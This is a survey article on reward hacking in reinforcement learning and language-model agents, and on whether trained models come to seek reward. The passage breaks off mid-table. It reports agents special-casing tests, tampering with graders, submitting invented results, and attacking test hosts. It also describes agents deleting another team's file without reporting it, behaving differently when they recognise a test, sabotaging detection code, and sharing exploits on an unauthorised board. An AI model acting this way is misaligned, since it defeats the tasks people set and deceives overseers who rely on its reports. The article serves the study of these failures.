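At first the robot replaces idling with vacuuming, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once it has no idling left to replace, it can raise the proxy only by vacuuming instead of dusting, and the true reward falls back to where it began.

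The same picture works for larger problems. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction inside the solid also raises the true return. At a wall the path has to bend, and the new direction may lower the true return. The path bends again at further walls, so the risk grows as optimisation continues. The true return is less likely to fall when the angle between the rewards is smaller.

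This leads to a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy π_i for which the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_1\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance between the two occupancy measures, η. On the right, MR₁ is the proxy reward after removing any part that doesn't affect how policies rank. When the gain is this small, the path has turned so far from the proxy's direction that continuing would lower the return under some reward within angle θ of the proxy. For the cleaning robot, θ is 60° and the right side is 1.22. The first stage gains 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. The second would gain only 0.71, so training stops at the peak.

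Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true return on that path. The rule is therefore pessimistic, and it can stop optimisation while the true reward is still rising. If the robot's owner had instead valued vacuuming at 2, idling at 1 and dusting at 0, the angle would still be 60° and the robot would stop at the same point. Its true reward would be 1.33, although continuing would have raised it to 2.

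In 30,400 tests on small artificial environments, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an estimate of the occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment, and the guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ.

The researchers also explained the result in a blog post of the same name, *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*. John Wentworth objected in the comments that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. He gave the example of the British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes and then no longer even roughly tracked what the British wanted. One of the researchers replied that the angle θ covers all states and actions equally, so two rewards can look close on the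 states people usually see but be far apart by this measure. That answers the objection in theory, but it makes θ harder to estimate, because the designer has to know how the rewards compare in situations that have never come up.

### Capability thresholds

A more capable agent may also find an exploit that a weaker one misses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some tests, the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. On five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. On four of those five, the drop was abrupt and the agents began to behave in a qualitatively different way.

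In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a busy road. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks slowed the other traffic slightly and merged. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because some cars never reached their destinations. A designer who tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would have expected further improvement.

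This happened even when the two rewards were strongly correlated. In most cases examined, proxy and true reward were positively correlated even under the trained policy. But greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. More capable agents flew better, survived longer and so scored more points.

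Gao and colleagues found no similar effect of size in language models. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked in gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, and both models may have been able to produce the same faulty responses. In the traffic simulation, the large and small networks clearly differed in which exploits they found.

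### A wider search finds both

The smaller networks in the traffic task did not exploit the faulty reward because their search failed to find a way to do so. A designer who noticed only that they had settled on a policy early might have added exploration or used a larger network, and ended up with the stopped cars.

The remedies for narrow search in language models carry the same risk. BroRL, for example, increases the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. If one in 1,000 attempts uses a trick that fools the checker, the trick appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 40% of groups of 512. It earns the same reward as a rare correct solution because both pass the check.

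*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes this argument to its limit. Its model covers agents that pursue a fixed reward for outcomes and know their environment well enough to find the policy that maximises that reward. Random or simple behaviour is safe in this model because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

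Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain. The bound grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be available to the agent. Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an unrelated reward scores about 0.01, the bound is roughly 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. They expect vastly larger figures in complex environments, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes. The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular than that, so a proxy may generalise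 better than the theorem allows.

### Good proxies and limited pressure

A proxy is safe to maximise if it is accurate enough for every option. If its score is always within ε of the true value, the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Wentworth also makes this argument, and adds that real proxies fail because they are accurate only in familiar conditions. Automatic checkers of final answers seem closer to meeting this standard, since a correct answer is correct in any conditions. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checkers also pass a correct guess with invented reasoning.

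A proxy does not have to be accurate everywhere if optimisation stops before reaching the places where the proxy fails. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the designer's preferences can produce better results than no optimisation, if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer still has to find one. Experiments suggest that this is often possible. Gao and colleagues' gold reward rose well above its starting level before it fell, and in about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' tests the true reward did not rise and then fall.

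The designer has to know how much optimisation is too much, but can't tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising after the real result has peaked. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had the gold reward to compare against. Without a gold reward, the designer needs either fresh judgements of the real results during training or a limit set in advance, such as a KL penalty or a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the top one.

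## Reward hacking by language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools to run commands, edit files and read the results, sometimes for hours, before it submits anything. The CoastRunners boat needed many episodes of trial and error to find its lagoon, but a coding agent can find a loophole during a single task by reading the test file, working out what the tests check and writing code that satisfies them. It can often also infer or guess that its work will be graded.

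### What the behaviour looks like

Special-casing is the simplest form of reward hacking. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts lists and supplies tests that use two example lists. An agent can write a function that checks for those two lists and returns a stored answer for each. The tests pass, but the function fails on any other list.

An agent can also change the tests or something else the grade depends on, such as the clock that times a program. This is reward tampering, as when the GenProg patch deleted the answer files. An agent can instead misreport its work by skipping a step and submitting invented results.

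*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case of misreporting by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the program that checked submissions, inferred that it never loaded the trained classifier, and submitted an empty file with plausible numbers. Its written reasoning presented this as a sensible use of limited time. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, which typically treated the exploit as ordinary efficiency.

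Researchers do not always agree on whether a shortcut counts as gaming. In another of Thaman's cases, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, had to pick out entries from a 50 MB log. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight. The answers were right, and the instructions did not mention the file. Thaman counts the run as an exploit. Other researchers count only actions that break a stated rule or go beyond a stated scope, so rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

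### Gaming and the amount of reinforcement learning

Thaman tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each agent had a command line and 15 minutes per task, and the prompt did not mention cheating or oversight. Every task had an honest solution. The grader recomputed the answers outside the agent's reach, and Thaman used fixed rules to search each run's log for exploits. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

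These are the exploit rates for seven of the models, on the standard tasks and on harder versions of them:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model. With about 275 scored runs per model, their rates correspond to roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown by type of task is less trustworthy. The paper gives V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for all four types, but at that sample size a single exploit would put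 the rate for one type above 1%.

The comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero was not trained on the example answers that V3 learned from, which may have taught V3 to do tasks in the expected way, so the gap could come from that missing training rather than from reinforcement learning. Thaman notes that models with more emphasis on reinforcement learning also had higher exploit rates at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Anthropic pair is weak support, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no exploits on the standard tasks, is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and can also reason at length before it answers.

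Heavy reinforcement learning therefore does not determine how much a model will game its tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own cybersecurity tests, finding that cheating depended substantially on how developers had trained a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable it was.

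The update rule gives a reason to expect reward hacking on problems that a model cannot yet solve honestly. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to one such problem. Seven are honest and fail, and one passes by special-casing. The average score is 1/8, so the update strengthens the special-casing answer with a weight of 7/8 and weakens each honest attempt with a weight of 1/8. If three of the honest answers had also passed, the average would be 1/2, and the exploit would get a weight of 1/2, the same as each honest success.

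Thaman found a related effect in models that had finished training: all 13 had higher exploit rates on harder tasks. These tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are not individually significant, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be chance. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) likewise concludes that models may cheat more severely when stuck.

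Longer workflows had a similar effect. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose moderately up to four steps and then sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, because the grader uses data the agent never sees. An agent may be more likely to take a shortcut when it cannot tell whether its honest work is good enough, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

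### The gridworlds in text

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) trained agents that began with random moves. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted those gridworlds to text and gave them to four language models with no training on the task. Each model saw the grid as characters, along with its available actions and a history of four steps. The prompt did not explain the goal, the reward or the dangers.

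The clearest case of gaming was in the tomato-watering task. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of 3.4, which is consistent with using the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures, so it did not use the bucket, but it also watered few tomatoes.

The boat race is harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop, stepping on and off one arrow tile, and in one run it continued even after it had written in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove round the track and scored higher on both the visible measure (24.1 against 9.4) and the hidden one (48.4 against 12.7). GPT-5-mini's loop did not earn it more reward than normal laps would have, so its result looks as much like poor search as like gaming.

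In two other games, the score can be misleading without the transcript. In one, a supervisor, when present, penalises a dangerous shortcut. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were ignoring the supervisor rather than exploiting its absence. In the other, the hidden score rewards an agent for not evading a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but only because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

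Since the prompts withheld the goal, some of the failures could be misunderstandings. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that its sibling model reached without being told. They conclude that the prompt is not the main problem, but the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models' scores, so the missing goal did matter for this model.

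Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose reliably, while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Finer credit for individual actions, prompts that encouraged exploration and an entropy bonus did not change the pattern. They attribute it to too little exploration, arguing that the models can earn some reward from the start and settle on that behavior before finding the safe policy.

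That account can only be part of the explanation. As in the original specification games, the visible reward does not favor a safe policy, even when the model finds one by chance, so it is unsurprising that the remedies for narrow search did not help.

### Outside evaluations, 2025 to 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI-research tasks. On a larger set of general software tasks, the rate was below 1%. The model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which METR considered a likely reason for the difference. A year later, Thaman found a similar pattern across four kinds of work. o3 cheated most often when it had to speed up a program, where it could improve the measured time without improving the code.

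Cybersecurity tests give an agent more ways to cheat, because an agent asked to break into one system can also attack the system that runs the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Models cheated without being prompted to, and their tactics included searching online for solutions and attacking the computer that hosted the test. AISI used a language model to search each record for violations, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases.

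*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports the security company Dreadnode's audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, and cheating inflated some individual scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, and one found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

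Some of that cheating was debatable, because only the stricter prompts prohibited searching the web for solutions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, and under it the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Many of the models had therefore been taking shortcuts that they would give up when told to. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

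The latest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its reward-hacking test, which covers ordinary work tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent satisfied the literal request but defeated its purpose, even though there was no faulty test to exploit.

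The tracker's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for the Claude models and Grok in this table come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
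| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of the 20 tested. Small differences among the lowest rates mean little, since a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. One scenario cannot explain the difference between 1% and 60%. All 20 models come from companies that use reinforcement learning at scale, so this difference again suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

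### Whether the fall is real

A model may score low on a test of cheating because it rarely cheats, or because it rarely cheats when it recognises a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to separate these explanations using a honeypot, an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53% of runs, but Fable 5.2 did so in only 7%.

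The post calls its findings "very tentative" because the work took only a couple of days. The author tested one added line in one environment, and chose that line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. This kind of announcement is also unlike anything a model normally sees. After a reader's comment, the author withdrew the original title, which had called Fable 5.2 very paranoid.

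A more innocent explanation is that the model may have read the line about measuring behaviour as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, since it suggests that behaviour matters. Kouremetis's stricter prompts also reduced cheating by stating rules. Testing a line that discouraged shortcuts without mentioning a test would help distinguish the two explanations.

Even so, the result makes a low published rate harder to interpret. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the honeypot without being told, the 34% may understate how often it would cheat in ordinary work. But it cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, so part of the improvement may be real.

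The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. The author skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had flagged and at first took them for false alarms, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference was enough to change what the code did.

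Fable 5.2 also cheated on a normal programming task with a flawed grader. The author tentatively concludes that it misreports and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to a more specific kind of exploit. The two models scored the same on Gray Swan's test, despite the threefold difference between them on the honeypots.

Anthropic's own tests show the same difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, such signs seemed connected to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic did little to estimate how the model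 would have behaved if it hadn't thought it was being tested. That belief may have made little difference to many of the choices, or it may have changed some from cheating to honesty.

User reports avoid the problem of agents recognising tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as false reporting of a metric and 45 as tampering with tests, with some overlap. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the total number of tasks is unknown, so the collection cannot give a rate. It does suggest that these behaviours also occur outside tests, and that users more often complain of agents doing more than they asked.

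### From gaming to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found reason to think that gaming may affect more than the task at hand, which would make it more than a problem of software quality. They taught a pretrained model about certain ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real environments that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

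The researchers then tested the model in situations unrelated to passing programming tests. Other kinds of misbehaviour increased at about the point in training when cheating became common. The model sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, and it co-operated with people who described harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

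One interpretation is that the model learns something general from cheating, such as that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. In support of this, the spread largely disappeared when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, a remedy known as inoculation prompting. Training still rewarded the same actions, but they no longer counted as breaking a rule.

The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where those exploits worked. Other studies also suggest that it can happen. Thaman cites a 2025 experiment in which training on harmless, low-stakes examples of reward hacking led models to new kinds of gaming and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 with a similar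 result for models that learned to cheat during training.

### Copying between agents

Gaming can also spread between agents without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited special-casing and changing the tests, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking these rules, so cheating was unusually easy to identify.

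Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The cause turned out to be one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, whereas only 4 of 68 team agents did so without it. Telling agents what the grader would accept was enough to make many of them ignore an explicit rule. (Whether this means that they were pursuing the grader's approval is a separate question.)

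Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of developers may depend on the model and the setting.

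An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing it a method or by suggesting that the method is allowed. Vaid's experiments support both explanations. Agents working alone cheated in 12 of 60 cases after seeing a working exploit with no author or label, compared with 4 of 60 without seeing one, which shows the effect of the method itself. To test the effect of permission, Vaid kept the exploit the same and changed the record's description of it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

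Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had marked as accepted.

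The habit carried over to new work in some conditions. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether a cheat spreads seems to depend heavily on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming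 problems with a single faulty test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case from July 2026. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test, had used an unauthorised message board to share ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. It also found that 700 of them went on to join an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

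## Whether trained systems come to pursue reward itself

In the experiments on copied cheating, agents broke an explicit rule far more often when their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. They may have been choosing whatever they believed the grader would reward, or training may have left them with a habit of making tests pass, which that statement triggered. Training selects for reward in either case, but the trained model does not necessarily choose its actions by working out what will score well.

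Reward-seeking means choosing behaviour according to what the system believes its grader rewards. (To say that a model pursues something is a way of predicting what it will do, and does not assume that the network contains anything like a desire.) People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Games the reward | Does not game the reward |
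|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model stores the tests' answers in its code because it concludes that this will score higher | A model considers storing the answers but decides that a grader would probably catch it |
| **Not reward-seeking** | The CoastRunners boat, which has no concept of a grader | A model solves the task as intended without considering its score |

The two models in the right-hand column produce the same honest code, so a developer who sees only the code cannot tell them apart.

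### Turner's argument

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that care mainly about reward for its own sake. The argument goes as follows:

1. Reward scales the update to the parameters, and the agent need never observe it.
2. The update makes the agent's actions more likely in similar situations. This tends to strengthen the computation that led to them.
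3. While an agent learns a task, that computation is mostly about the task. A robot learning to put rubbish in a bin computes where the rubbish is and how to grip it.
4. Training therefore builds up habits of dealing with rubbish. The robot would come to pursue reward only if thoughts about reward had often led to actions that scored well.

Turner imagines that a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, and that the robot eventually learns what the button does. The robot could press the button itself, but past updates strengthened its computations about rubbish, so nothing in its training has given it a reason to do so.

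Turner argues that training can keep the policies with the highest return without producing policies that pursue return. If selecting for a result always produced agents that pursue it, people would try to leave as many descendants as possible, because natural selection favoured those who left more. Yet people use contraception. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the CoinRun agents got reward only from the coin but learned to run past it.

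The claim has limits, some of which Turner states. It concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without planning from a model of the world. A program designed to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at that prediction. Turner denies only that reward becomes an agent's main, intrinsic goal, so reward could still be a minor goal or a means to something else. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the general statement that reward strengthens the computation that precedes it. An update changes whichever parameters make the action more likely, and those may not be the ones that produced it.

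For language models, the weakest step in Turner's argument is the assumption that the learner thinks only about its task. A robot that starts with random movements has no concept of reward, but a pretrained model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, unit tests and graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit. If such attempts score better than others, Turner's own account implies that training will strengthen the reasoning behind them.

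### One strategy for many graders

A model can learn a separate habit for each kind of task, or it can learn to seek reward by working out what the grader checks and supplying that. Reward-seeking is harder, but it is useful on any graded task. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies this with a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why. Under GRPO, the amount by which one batch strengthens a behaviour is roughly

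$$\Delta\theta = c\,q\,\bar{A}$$

where q is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the group average, and c is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose a task-specific habit appears in 10% of attempts at its own task, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of attempts at every task, with the same average advantage. If the model trains on 10 tasks in turn, the reasoning gets ten small pushes, which add up to a tenth of the push that each habit gets. With 1,000 tasks, they add up to ten times as much.

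In this example the two are equal at 100 tasks. If reasoning about the grader were ten times rarer, they would be equal at 1,000. *Physics of RL* describes a similar trade-off in its own model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

The calculation assumes that an update on one task carries over fully to the others, and a comment on *Physics of RL* raises the same concern about the post. If learning to anticipate the checker of a Python exercise teaches a model nothing about the checker of a proof, extra variety gives reward-seeking no advantage. The advantage also disappears on any task where the ordinary habit already earns full reward. But the comment points out that reasoning about reward may improve faster than other habits, because it can lead the model to try effective strategies it would not otherwise explore.

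### Fitness-seekers

This argument also applies to aims other than reward. In training, passing a check leads to a high reward, which leads to an update that makes the same behaviour more common in the model the developer eventually deploys. A model that aimed at any link in this chain would do well in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, calls systems with such aims fitness-seekers and treats reward-seekers as one type among several.

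The types would behave differently in some situations. Suppose a developer tells a model that a test will be scored but that nobody will use the score for training. A model that aims for high scores would still try to get one, but a model that aims to have its behaviour reinforced would have no reason to.

Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and describes its types as idealised, with blurry boundaries. One reason for doubt is that a developer can make better motivations nearly as successful in training. A model that refuses to exploit a faulty test normally earns less reward than one that exploits it. But with inoculation prompting, where the prompt permits the exploit, a model that follows instructions can earn the same reward.

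A model's aims may also depend on the setting. It could try to make checks pass whenever it writes code but not pursue a high score in conversation. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intentions behave identically. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed to match.

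They had reasons not to rely on a model's written reasoning. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often does not match what it then does. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked either. The preferences were deliberately false and often absurd, such as a rule from OpenAI's leaders that programmers must use for-loops, and a model that reads this in a prompt may not believe it. A capable model may also recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It would have passed as loyal to users while acting entirely on its beliefs about the grader. (The researchers chose their transcripts as striking examples, so these show what can happen but not how often.)

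Instead, they fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, written as though the claim were true. Each set had about 4,600 documents. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models responded, because a model might otherwise just imitate the behaviour it had read about.

Early versions taught the model about one party at a time. This did not work, because a model that reads that graders like a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The researchers saw something similar in a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

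The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader, G, prefers some feature f while another party, D, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. With R for the share of outputs that have the feature, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

Suppose f is the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the opposite is an ordinary loop. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that simply tended to use comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero, and one that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

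The researchers used this feature and two others with no right answer: the type of quotation mark and how a program handles errors. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law that the model had little reason to care about. For many of the results, they converted each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before taking the difference, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

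To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly favoured the party each version had learned to please. They then tested a version Redwood Research had separately trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to cheat had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader, even on a matter of style unrelated to cheating.

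A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5. Its gap moved far less than the first one's, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly. This makes it less likely that the method produces a large gap for every model trained to cheat.

### Promises broken by o3 checkpoints

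The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the researchers set users, leadership and EU law against each other, the gaps stayed comparatively flat. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone.

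The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In an evaluation called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it cannot complete the task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

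| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
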